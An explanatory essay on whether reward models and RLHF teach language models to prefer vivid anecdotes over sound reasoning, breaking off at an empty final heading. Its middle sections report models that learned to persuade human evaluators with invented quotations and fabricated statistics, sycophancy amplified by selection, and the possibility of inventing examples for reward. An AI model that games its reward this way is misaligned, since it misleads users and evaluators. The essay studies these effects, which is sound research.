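# Whether reward models favor vivid illustration over sound argument

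## How reward models work and what makes an argument sound

A reward model is a program that scores the answers of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers adjust the language model until it writes answers that score well. Most reward models learn from the choices of people who read two answers to the same request and pick the one they think is better. These people don't have to explain their choices, so the training data look the same whether they picked an answer because its reasons support its conclusion or because it opens with a vivid story. If people prefer such stories often enough, the process could teach language models to use vivid illustrations without arguing soundly. Finding out whether this happens requires knowing how people's choices become scores and what separates a sound argument from one that readers merely like.

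### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Training starts from a model that has learned to predict text and then to follow instructions. Developers give it a prompt, collect two answers and show both to a rater. They ask raters to choose between answers rather than write their own because judging is far easier than writing, as the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject. Raters for early versions of Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale with no middle, so they had to lean one way, while Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, lets visitors declare a tie. Almost all developers then keep only which answer won, and the resulting pairs are the preference data. In one of Lambert's made-up pairs, one answer is "Paris" and the other adds the year 987 and the Eiffel Tower. The imaginary rater picks the longer one, but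 the label doesn't show whether the date, the landmark or the length was the reason.

The reward model is usually a language model with one part replaced: where it used to pick the next word, it now puts out one number for the whole answer. To fit those numbers to the choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers and d is the gap r(A) − r(B), then

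P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

The predicted probability that a rater prefers one answer to another is the logistic function of the gap between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer 73%, a gap of 2 gives it 88% and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Only differences matter, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same prediction as scores of −3 and −4 (Lambert, *Lecture 2*). Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the rater's actual choice. If the chosen answer scores one point higher than the other, the penalty is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the penalty is 1.31, and training changes the model's parameters more.

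The formula can also convert a preference rate into a score gap. Suppose that raters who see two equally well-argued answers pick the more vivid one 60% of the time. A gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, reproduces that rate, so a reward model that fits its data perfectly will add about 0.41 points for vividness. This bonus accurately reflects the raters' taste and is not a fitting error. Reward models also pick up cruder biases, such as favoring length and bold type, which Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) try to suppress in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*.

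The last step trains the language model itself, called the policy. In the simplest version, the policy writes ten to thirty answers to each prompt, and developers train it on the one that scores highest. Reinforcement learning does this continuously. In GRPO, a common method, the policy writes a group of answers, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

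Developers usually add a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting model. The policy that best balances reward against this penalty multiplies the starting model's odds between two answers by e^(score gap/β). With β at 0.1, the gap of 0.41 turns even odds into about 58 to 1. Real training runs stop short of that optimum, and developers choose β partly to prevent such extremes, but training can still turn a slight preference among raters into a nearly consistent one in the model.

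### Judges that write out a verdict

Scoring reward models give a score without explaining it, which *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) lists as one of their limits. The main alternative is an LLM judge, a language model that reads both answers and states in words which is better. Developers can prompt an existing model to do this or train one on preference data. They tend to call the trained kind a generative reward model. Lambert writes that LLM judges are cheap to set up but tend to do worse than trained reward models on tests built for reward models.

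Training seems to change that. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a scoring model and a judge from the same small Llama model and the same labeled pairs, and the judge ranked answers significantly better on two benchmarks. Most of that advantage disappeared when they used the judge for reinforcement learning, which needs a number. The usual number is the probability that the judge assigns to the verdict "A", but after written reasoning that probability often no longer distinguishes a narrow win from a clear one. Wang and colleagues instead compared the policy's answers with each other and rewarded each answer by how many others it beat. Together with a variant that saves computation by comparing answers against a few fixed ones, this raised the trained policy's result on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat answers, from 35.8% to 41.3%.

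A reward model that writes out its reasons isn't necessarily judging the reasoning in the answers it compares. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a technical report from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes an example. NVIDIA trained a large Qwen model to discuss the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, give each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and rank the pair on a scale from 1 (the first answer is far superior) to 6 (the second is far superior). Its training reward was the negative of the sum of three terms: the helpfulness scores' distance from those in the data, the ranking's distance from the one in the data, and a penalty for breaking the output format. No term graded the written discussion. If the model praised an answer's logic and matched the raters' scores and ranking in the correct format, it got full reward whether or not that logic was sound. If the raters' labels favor vivid illustration,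 the model learns to favor it too, and may give plausible reasons for doing so.

NVIDIA then used this judge to train the policy, with 16 answers to each prompt. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 comparisons, so the developers arranged the answers in a ring and compared each with its neighbor, which takes 16. They also had the judge see each answer in both positions, since judges can favor whichever answer comes first. For a later model, NVIDIA returned to comparing all pairs, according to *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). The Chinese developer DeepSeek also uses a generative reward model, in DeepSeek-V4, for tasks whose answers are hard to verify, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). Arguments about public policy are hard to verify in this way, because there is no answer key for questions such as whether a city should lower its speed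 limit.

### Cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness

Logicians call an argument sound if its premises are true and its form is deductively valid, meaning that the conclusion cannot be false when the premises are true. Hardly any argument in ordinary prose meets this standard. For example, someone might argue that a lower speed limit would reduce traffic deaths in their city because several similar cities lowered their limits and had fewer deaths afterward. Every premise may be true and the conclusion still false, because the police may never enforce the new limit. Such arguments are defeasible, meaning that they do support their conclusions, but further information can remove that support.

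Validity doesn't help grade everyday arguments. The argument from similar cities is invalid, but so is an argument from the mayor's horoscope, so validity can't show that one is better than the other. Adding the premise "whatever worked there will work here" makes the first argument valid but leaves the reader as unsure as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* suggests that probability theory and logics built for defeasible reasoning may suit everyday argument better.

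*Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) surveys argumentation theory and provides a more usable standard. It sorts the many things people mean by a good argument into three categories.

- Cogency is logical quality. An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable (rationally worthy of belief), relevant to the conclusion, and together sufficient to draw it.
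- Effectiveness is rhetorical quality. Argumentation is effective if it persuades its audience, or strengthens agreement that is already there. Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, fitting style and good order all contribute.
- Reasonableness is the quality of a contribution to a dispute. Argumentation is reasonable if it helps to settle the issue in a way the audience can accept, which includes answering the objections one could expect.

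Cogency requires acceptable premises instead of true ones, since the truth is often unknown, and sufficient support for the conclusion instead of validity. An argument that meets all the conditions of cogency is seldom sound in the logician's sense, but it is sound in the everyday sense, which is the more useful one for judging prose.

Wachsmuth and colleagues had three annotators score 304 arguments from debate websites from 1 to 3 on cogency and effectiveness, and the two scores correlated at 0.81. On similar material, a reward model that had learned only what persuades would usually rank the more cogent argument first. A test made of ordinary pairs is therefore weak evidence that a model rewards cogency, because the more effective argument will hardly ever be the less cogent one. Part of the correlation may come from annotators who could not distinguish the two qualities (all three agreed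 on cogency for only 40% of the texts). The collection is also poorly suited to studying vivid writing. Emotional appeal correlated weakly with every other quality scored, but 235 of the 304 texts got the middle score for it, which Wachsmuth and colleagues attribute to the many arguments that made no use of emotion.

More texts got the lowest mark for sufficiency (172) than for relevance (25). People on debate sites mostly give relevant reasons but conclude too much from them.

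The Bradley-Terry formula can model judgments of a single quality as well as overall preference, and researchers have used it on cogency alone. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) uses a collection of 1,271 arguments and 13,952 comparisons in which crowd workers chose the better argument on logical, rhetorical or dialectical quality, judging each quality separately. A chatbot's reward model uses the same arithmetic, but its raters are asked "which answer is better?", so each rater decides how much logic should count.

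### When an example is evidence

Illustration covers the anecdotes, examples, imagery and particular cases that make a point easy to picture. An anecdote is a short account of a single episode. Vividness is how strongly a passage calls up a scene or a feeling in the reader. Concreteness is the presence of specific details such as numbers, names and technical terms. A passage can be illustrative without being concrete, as in "Imagine a truck that cannot stop in time," or concrete without being illustrative, as in "The median speed on Elm Street fell by 2.1 mph." A computer can count numbers and names far more easily than mental images, so readers can easily mistake a finding about concreteness for one about illustration.

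An example can be part of a sound argument. According to ICAR's *Example*, an entry in an online dictionary of argumentation by the linguist Christian Plantin, an example is one of a group of cases that fall under the same definition, law or principle, and it can establish, clarify or explain that principle. It is evidence only when it helps to establish the principle, and how strong that evidence is depends on the claim. One snowy city where a 20 mph limit worked disproves the claim that such a limit cannot work in a snowy city. But a single city is very weak evidence that lower limits usually reduce deaths. Results from a large number of cities that nobody picked for their results would be better evidence.

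An example that only explains a point can be removed without weakening the argument. If a writer describes a driver and a child to show how stopping distance works, removing that description makes the point harder to understand but takes away no evidence, because the physics still supports the conclusion.

A writer who draws a general rule from one striking case makes a faulty generalization, a conclusion about all or most cases based on too few of them or on unrepresentative ones. Wachsmuth and colleagues follow the logician T. Edward Damer in treating every fallacy as a breach of one or more conditions of good argument. Faulty generalization breaches the condition of sufficiency. The mistake is easy to miss because the case itself may be true and relevant. Plantin points out that the French essayist Julien Benda came close to making it in 1927, when he used three examples to support his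 complaint that the historical examples behind a supposed "law" of human evolution were insignificant in number.

### Four answers about a speed limit

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a city should lower its speed limit from 30 to 20 mph. The four answers below each have 57 words and reach the same conclusion. We assume every fact in them is true, so that their premises are equally acceptable.

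| Answer | Text |
|---|---|
| Vivid and sound | Picture a girl chasing a ball into the road fifty feet ahead of you. From 20 mph you stop in about forty feet, and she picks up the ball. From 30 you need seventy-five, and you hit her. The slower drive costs most trips a minute or two. The city should lower its limit on residential streets. |
| Vivid and faulty | In Millbrook a van killed a boy outside the bakery, and his mother kept a candle in its window all winter. Then the town lowered its limit to 20 mph. A year has passed without a death, and children chalk the sidewalk again. Lower limits stop traffic deaths. The city should lower its limit on residential streets. |
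| Plain and sound | A car traveling at 20 mph needs only about forty feet to stop, and one at 30 mph about seventy-five. Drivers at the lower speed can therefore avoid some collisions with pedestrians and make the others less severe. The slower drive costs most trips a minute or two. The city should lower its limit on residential streets. |
| Plain and faulty | The town of Millbrook had one traffic death, of a pedestrian, in the year before it lowered its limit from 30 to 20 mph. In the first full year after the change took effect, it had none. The experience of Millbrook shows that lower limits stop traffic deaths. The city should lower its limit on residential streets. |

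Both sound answers rest on stopping distances and the small amount of time lost by driving slower. The argument is defeasible (perhaps nobody would obey the limit), but it gives a fair reason to act. The girl in the vivid version explains the distances, but the argument doesn't depend on her. Both faulty answers infer a general law from one town and two years, and the candle and the chalk add no evidence for it. If deaths in Millbrook fall at random and average one a year, then about 37% of years pass without any, whatever the limit.

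Four answers make six possible comparisons. To see what each can reveal, imagine a reward model that simply adds points for vividness and points for cogency. In one version cogency earns 2 points and vividness 1; in the other the weights are the opposite way round. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives these chances that the first answer in each pair wins:

| Comparison | Cogency counts more | Vividness counts more |
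|---|---|---|
| Vivid sound against plain sound | 73% | 88% |
| Vivid faulty against plain faulty | 73% | 88% |
| Vivid sound against vivid faulty | 88% | 73% |
| Plain sound against plain faulty | 88% | 73% |
| Vivid sound against plain faulty | 95% | 95% |
| Vivid faulty against plain sound | 27% | 73% |

The winner changes only in the last row, the one comparison that sets the two qualities against each other by pairing a vivid faulty answer with a plain sound one. Each of the first four rows compares an approximate counterfactual pair, meaning two versions of one answer edited to differ, as far as possible, in a single feature. Such pairs can show that a reward model favors vividness, but a model that prefers good arguments to bad ones may favor it too, and there is nothing wrong with preferring the livelier of two sound answers. In the fifth row, one answer is both vivid and sound, and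 the result is 95% either way.

Measuring vividness and cogency separately and subtracting is a valid shortcut only if their effects on the score are additive, and they may not be. A moving story could help a weak argument more than a strong one by drawing attention away from the gap in the weak argument's reasoning.

Both versions of the model give the vivid sound answer the top score, so a developer who inspects only the best answers would not see how the versions differ. If a policy trained by GRPO wrote exactly these four answers, the group average would be 1.5 points. The version that puts cogency first gives the plain sound answer 2 points and the vivid faulty one 1, so training makes the plain sound answer more likely. With the weights reversed, training makes the vivid faulty answer more likely and the plain sound one less likely. How much harm this does depends on how often the policy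 can find an answer that is both vivid and sound, and on most hard questions a sound argument is harder to find than a vivid story.

Even the decisive pair differs in more than vividness and soundness. The plain, sound answer contains four speeds and distances, while the vivid, faulty one contains a single speed, so a reward model that scores answers higher when they contain more numbers would favor the sound answer for a reason unrelated to its logic.

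## The case that preference training rewards illustration over reasoning

If preference training teaches models to illustrate instead of reason, raters must sometimes choose an answer like the vivid, faulty one about Millbrook over the plain, sound one about stopping distances. They could do so without liking bad arguments, because they have little time and a story is easier to notice than a gap in an argument. The reward model learns from their choices, and optimization magnifies what it learned. The evidence for the first few steps is decent but mostly indirect, and the later steps follow largely from arithmetic.

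### What a hurried rater notices

In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained annotators compared pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset, taking a median of 47 to 48 seconds per judgment. For *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), De Langis, Walker and colleagues recorded what 300 crowd workers read in 1,000 pairs from the same dataset by blurring the text until the workers uncovered it with the mouse. A prompt and its two answers averaged 356 words. The workers rarely skipped words near the start of an answer but skipped more and more toward the end, and they often decided before finishing. This favors answers that open with a vivid illustration, and readers may miss a caveat that one example proves little, since it usually comes later.

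Pairs of raters who disagreed had skipped no more of the text than pairs who agreed, so de Langis and colleagues suggest that skimming doesn't necessarily harm the labels. This is only partly reassuring, because two raters who skip the same last paragraph can agree and both be wrong. How fast raters work also depends on the task. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports that annotators took 419 seconds to rank each pair of long answers to deliberately difficult questions.

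*Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts* (Mar, Li and colleagues, 2021) pooled experiments with more than 33,000 participants and found that people understand stories more easily than essays and remember them better. The experiments did not test whether stories are also more persuasive.

*Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence that illustration hides gaps in reasoning. The study started with short fallacious arguments, such as the claim that ferrets must make wonderful pets because more and more people keep them. Language models were then instructed to add an anecdote, a mental picture or loaded words without changing the reasoning. The ferret argument gained an image of the animals darting playfully around the room. Readers of the embellished versions were 5.5% less accurate, in relative terms, at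 saying whether an argument was fallacious, and their score for naming the type of fallacy was 14.5% lower. They rated the embellished arguments only slightly more convincing than the originals, but they found arguments more convincing when they detected no fallacy in them.

These readers were looking for fallacies, and raters comparing two chatbot answers usually aren't, so raters may miss more. But a drop of 5.5% is small, so the case has to rest mainly on raters overlooking flaws in any kind of prose, with vivid writing making them a little more likely to do so.

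### From missed flaws to a wrong score

Suppose that raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with

score = 1.0 × soundness + 0.5 × vividness

where each trait counts as 1 if the answer has it and 0 if it doesn't. The plain sound answer scores 1.0 and the vivid faulty one 0.5, so the sound answer wins 62% of the time. Now let raters miss many of the flaws, so that the weight on soundness falls to 0.4. The scores become 0.4 and 0.5, and the sound answer wins only 47.5% of the time. The raters like vividness exactly as much as before.

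The weight would be about 0.4 if raters noticed the flaw about four times in ten and otherwise treated the two arguments as equally good. Raters would choose the two answers equally often if they noticed the flaw about half the time. If they noticed it 5.5% less often, as in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the weight would fall from 0.4 to about 0.38 and the sound answer's share from 47.5% to 47%.

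Hiring more raters wouldn't correct a bias caused by haste, because haste affects everyone who works under the same deadline. It mostly affects how well they judge reasoning, which takes longer to assess than vividness. Random carelessness would instead weaken every preference alike, including the one for vividness. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the general point that the effects of working conditions shared by many raters can pass into the reward model and from there into the language model's behavior, but it presents this as a plausible path to audit, not a measured effect.

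Training then enlarges the difference. Under the optimal policy, again with a penalty weight β of 0.1, the gap of 0.5 turns even odds into 148 to 1 for the plain sound answer if raters see the flaws. If they miss the flaws, the gap of 0.1 in the other direction turns even odds into 2.7 to 1 for the vivid faulty answer. A shift of less than 15 percentage points in the raters' choices therefore changes which answer the policy is more likely to give.

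### Picking the best of sixteen

Real answers are more or less vivid and more or less sound, and a policy can improve on both at once. To see what happens then, measure each trait in standard deviations among the policy's answers to one prompt and assume that both follow a bell curve. The policy writes 16 answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. On average, the highest of 16 draws from a bell curve lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean (1.766 before rounding). Each trait rises by that amount times its correlation with the score. If a is the weight on soundness, b the weight on vividness and ρ the correlation between the two traits, then

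gain in soundness = 1.77 × (a + bρ) / √(a² + b² + 2abρ)

Swapping a and b in the numerator gives the gain in vividness. In the table, b is always 0.5, and the gains are in standard deviations.

| Weight on soundness | Correlation between the traits | Gain in soundness | Gain in vividness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.53 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.58 | 1.16 |
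| 0.4 | −0.9 | −0.39 | 1.11 |

In the third row, raters miss many flaws, but vividness and soundness are independent. The chosen answers are much more vivid than the average candidate and also better argued. The taste for vividness does reduce the gain in soundness, which would have been 1.77 if answers were chosen for soundness alone. With a correlation of −0.5 between the traits, the gain in soundness falls by almost half, while the gain in vividness falls only a little. When the correlation is more negative than −0.8, the chosen answers are worse argued than a random pick.

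The threshold of −0.8 is the ratio of the weights, −0.4/0.5. If raters weigh soundness at least as heavily as vividness, the threshold is −1 or lower and no correlation can push soundness down. Preference training can therefore make reasoning worse than it was only if raters overlook so many flaws that vividness counts for more than soundness, and the policy's more vivid answers also tend strongly to be its less sound ones.

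Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a version of this that doesn't need bell curves. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on a reward model.) When a developer keeps the best of N answers, the average of any trait changes by

N × Cov(trait, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the given one, and Cov is the covariance. For reinforcement learning with a penalty, the change is the covariance between the trait and e^(score/β), divided by the average of e^(score/β). Either way, optimization increases a trait only if that trait is overrepresented among high-scoring answers. It doesn't create the bias, which has to come from the reward.

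They tested the idea on sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. For each prompt containing such a belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Selecting the highest-scoring of N answers then made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Sycophancy differs from vividness, but the result is a reason not to look only at averages. A reward model could favor sound arguments over all prompts taken together and still favor stories on some, such as questions about crime.

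A reward can also look reliable until someone optimizes it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. Two appear 49% of the time each and have quality 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and has quality 0.4. The reward is 0.6 times quality plus 0.4 times an irrelevant trait. It ranks the two common answers correctly, so it would appear to track quality in an ordinary test, but the rare answer has so much of the irrelevant trait that it scores highest. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring of 16 samples would get the rare answer 28% of the time, which is the chance that it appears at least once among them. If the irrelevant trait is vividness, optimization can lead a policy that rarely produces a moving but misleading story to produce it regularly.

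### When vividness and soundness compete

Illustration and reasoning need not conflict. The image of the girl chasing the ball makes the argument from stopping distances more vivid without weakening it, because the reader pictures the reason itself. The same is often true of explanations of how something works.

Vividness and sound reasoning can conflict when a question is about how often something happens. The best evidence that lower speed limits reduce deaths is a rate across many cities, which is hard to picture. A single case, such as the boy outside the bakery, is much easier to picture, so a more vivid answer will often rely on one. Caveats create a similar conflict, because noting that Millbrook's year without a death might be luck improves the reasoning but weakens the story.

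Length also matters, because 57 words can't fit the stopping distances as well as the candle and the chalk. A chatbot can write a longer answer that includes both, but if raters stop reading before the end, only the part they read can affect their ratings. And when the policy can't produce a striking example that is also true, it can earn reward by inventing one if the reward model gives higher scores to invented detail.

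If hardly any of the 16 answers to a hard question contains a sound argument, there is little soundness to select, however heavily the reward model weights it. Shapira and colleagues show that for a trait an answer either has or lacks, optimization changes how often it appears in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is how often the starting model produces it. This factor is 0.25 when half the answers are sound and about 0.01 when one in a hundred is. When so few answers are sound to begin with, soundness can't fall far, but nearly all of the optimization goes into making unsound answers more appealing.

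To test whether vividness and soundness compete, the right measure is their correlation among a model's answers to the same prompt before selection. Among a trained model's answers, the vivid ones can be worse argued because of selection alone. If the two traits are independent among the candidates, and the weights are 0.4 for soundness and 0.5 for vividness, their correlation among the winners of many best-of-16 contests is about −0.5, because an answer that was weak on one trait had to be strong on the other to win. Those same contests still raise average soundness by 1.10 standard deviations.

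### An experiment from 2024 and its critics

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was for a while the standard evidence that training on human preferences can favor persuasion over correctness. Its experiment used models with about seven billion parameters, which are now old and small, on two tasks. In the reading task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (word pieces) and argue for its choice. In the programming task, it had to write a program to solve a stated problem.

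Wen and colleagues trained the reading model against two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests of their own. They hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge whether the models' outputs from before and after training were correct. The readers had three minutes and could see the passage, while the programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

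The last two columns of the table give the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that the evaluators accepted as correct.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | False positives before training | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

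Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The evaluators hadn't become lazier, since readers used their full three minutes both times and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and false positives rose much less.

In the reading task, the trained model supported wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked quotations, argued consistently where the untrained model had contradicted itself, and made causal fallacies that were harder to spot. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about open-access publishing because of made-up statistics. These are ways to persuade without sound argument, but much of this isn't illustration. Consistency, if anything, makes an argument for a false conclusion plainer, and nobody scored the arguments for vividness.

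In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code and found that neither reward model in the reading task was given the story. Each got only the question, the two options and the argument, so it couldn't tell real quotations from invented ones. During training, the code also cut the policy's passages to a few hundred tokens, and in roughly 86% to 88% of cases the remaining text wasn't enough to determine the answer. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

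They then repeated the training with the general reward model, showing the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They also switched to a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They wrote that they had withheld the passage on purpose, because real people with limited time can't check a long article against every answer. They added that popular training software commonly cut off long inputs, and that they had never rewarded deception as such. A commenter on the forum objected that the original paper had presented its setup as natural, and the paper does claim to study "standard, innocuous practices". It never explains why they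 withheld the passage. An appendix omits the passage from its list of the reward models' inputs, but it also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, even though the policy saw part of it.

The reply has a point, since a rater who spends 48 seconds on a comparison isn't checking sources either. But a rater who rarely checks still gives correctness a small weight, while a reward model that can't check gives it almost none. The truncated passages made this worse, because a policy that can only guess the answer can improve only its argument for that answer. The reading experiment is therefore an extreme case of the arithmetic above, and is weak evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary training.

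The critique has gaps as well. Chandna and colleagues write that the missing text accounts entirely for the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy. But when they cut the text again and kept the newer model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance and the pattern didn't return, which contradicts their claim. They didn't rerun the task-specific reward model or the programming task, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They also hired no human evaluators, and they accept that optimizing for human feedback can give models an incentive to mislead.

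So the evaluators' false positives are still evidence about people. The evaluators could see the passage, though three minutes is enough to read perhaps a fifth of it, and they were paid more for being right. Even so, they accepted 65% to 70% of the wrong answers from a model that had learned to persuade a grader with no access to the passage.

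## The case that the charge is overstated

There are three replies to the charge. Illustration may deserve the reward it gets. Recent models may be harder to sway with a story than people are. And a judge that passes over a fallacy may have failed to detect it, which is a different fault from overvaluing stories. The evidence for the first two replies comes mostly from research on other subjects, such as voting and court rulings, so their strength depends on how well that research applies to reward models.

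### When a single case deserves the credit

A sound argument is of little use to a reader who can't follow it. People understand stories more easily than essays, so a rater who prefers the answer with the girl and the ball to the plain answer about stopping distances may be choosing the one that explains more.

Reasons and examples also tend to work together. On Change My View, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their minds. *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (2022) sorted the replies into six patterns of argument. The most successful was "causation and examples", and replies that mainly questioned relevance and presumptions were 42% less likely to change a mind. The study measured whether arguments persuaded people, not whether they were sound, but its results count against the assumption that people want examples in place of reasons.

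A single case can also be good evidence. Bardhi and Bobkova (2026), in *Anecdotes or Statistics?*, model an advocate who wants skeptical citizens to accept a new measure. The citizens differ, but those with similar demographics tend to fare alike under it. The advocate can present one person's outcome or an average over many people. Everyone responds more strongly to the average (the umbrella effect), but the anecdote's higher variance makes a very favorable result more likely (the wild-card effect). The anecdote is the advocate's better choice if the consensus needed is narrow enough.

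A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a city with ten neighborhoods of equal size is considering the 20 mph limit. Residents' benefits from the limit have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and residents support it if they expect their own benefit to be positive. The correlation between two residents' benefits is 0.8 if they live in the same neighborhood and 0.2 if they don't. The advocate must choose the kind of evidence before knowing the result.

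| Evidence | Chance of persuading the person's own neighborhood | Chance of persuading the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| One resident's outcome | 27% | 0.6% |
| City-wide average | 16% | 16% |

The umbrella effect is that a city-wide average one point better than expected raises all residents' expectations by a full point, while a single resident's outcome one point better than expected raises the neighbors' expectations by 0.8 and everyone else's by 0.2. But single outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 and the average only about 0.51, so a single outcome is far more likely to be good enough to change minds. An advocate should use the anecdote if they need only one neighborhood and the average if they need a majority of the city.

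The neighbors have good reason to be persuaded by the anecdote, because one resident's outcome explains 64% of the variance in the neighbors' benefits, while the city-wide average explains only 26%. For people in other neighborhoods, the same anecdote explains 4%. This is what Bardhi and Bobkova mean when they write that the anecdote's appeal has a "rational, informational basis". They also show that an advocate who can choose how many people to average over should use a local statistic that covers somewhat more people than the smallest group whose support is enough. As that group shrinks, the statistic becomes almost an anecdote.

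A chatbot usually answers one person. Someone deciding whether to retrain as a nurse at 45 may learn more from the experience of a similar person than from a national average. The average is a better guide for setting a city's speed limit, which affects everyone there. Raters are rarely the person who asked, so they are poorly placed to know whether an example resembles the user's situation.

Advocates who can look through many cases before choosing one are a bigger problem. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) models a sender who picks a true anecdote for a receiver who updates beliefs by the rules of probability and knows that the sender has an agenda. The receiver always learns something, and the sender can't shift the receiver's beliefs on average. But even a small difference between their preferences can lead the sender to choose extreme anecdotes, which are less informative than typical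 ones. A policy in training resembles this sender because it earns more reward for whatever raters like, and it can also make cases up. A hurried rater is unlikely to work out how the policy chose its case.

So only some illustration deserves to be rewarded. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of news passages that trigger cognitive biases, offers a usable way to tell which. It covers the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to respond more strongly to one named person than to figures about many. Under its definition, a personal story told alongside statistics doesn't trigger the bias, but a story that replaces the statistics does. The vivid, faulty answer about Millbrook is of the second kind. The charge applies to a reward model that favors illustration only to the extent that it favors answers of that kind.

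### Models that keep to the rule

The second reply rests on experiments in which language models had to apply a rule while reading a moving story. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, wrote nine cases about grade appeals, loans and emergency triage, each with a correct decision that followed from stated rules. In one, a lender requires a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant has 672, so the loan should be denied. One version of the prompt added a story of hardship and danger. A second added a neutral passage of about the same length, such as one about a botanical garden. A third changed the score to 700, which should change the decision. Three levels of emotional intensity and two writing styles brought the total to 162 prompts.

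Eight models answered each prompt 20 times. They included GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3, Grok 4.1 Fast and four models with public weights. Compared with the neutral passages, the emotional stories changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.4). When the facts themselves changed, the models gave the right new decision 82% of the time, so they weren't giving fixed answers. Most failures came from two grade appeals that depended on what counts as documentation.

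Chun and Elkins report the result as Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two proportions. The models' h was 0.003, and they put the usual range for people at 0.3 to 0.8. Near an approval rate of 50%, those values mean shifts of about 0.15 points for the models and 15 to 36 points for people. But the human range comes from older studies of other tasks, and nobody gave these nine cases to people. The closest of the older studies pooled 48 experiments on jurors who had to disregard inadmissible evidence and found an h of about 0.30 to 0.45.

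In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) compared GPT-4o with 31 US federal judges and 91 law students who had decided an appeal against a war crimes conviction in an experiment. Depending on the version of the case, the defendant either deeply regretted the war's violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or publicly ridiculed the tribunal. The precedent favored either the conviction or reversal. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations.

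In a regression, the judges were 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction when the defendant was unsympathetic than when the defendant was sympathetic, with a confidence interval from 8 to 61. GPT-4o was 6 points less likely, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The contrast was sharpest when the precedent favored conviction and the defendant was sympathetic. In those cases, GPT-4o upheld every conviction, the students 91% and the judges 40%. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written explanations, so a written verdict can leave out what influenced it.

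In a second experiment, reported in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 and 61 federal judges a dispute about which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in all 200 runs, and the judges did so 52% of the time. But sympathy for one party or the other had no significant effect on either GPT-5 or the judges. The judges applied a legal cap on damages in 31% of their decisions, although the law called for it in 46%. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges thought it unjust to limit the compensation of a badly injured woman. So people don't always follow a sympathetic story, and they may have a reason when they depart from a rule.

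### From applying a rule to grading an argument

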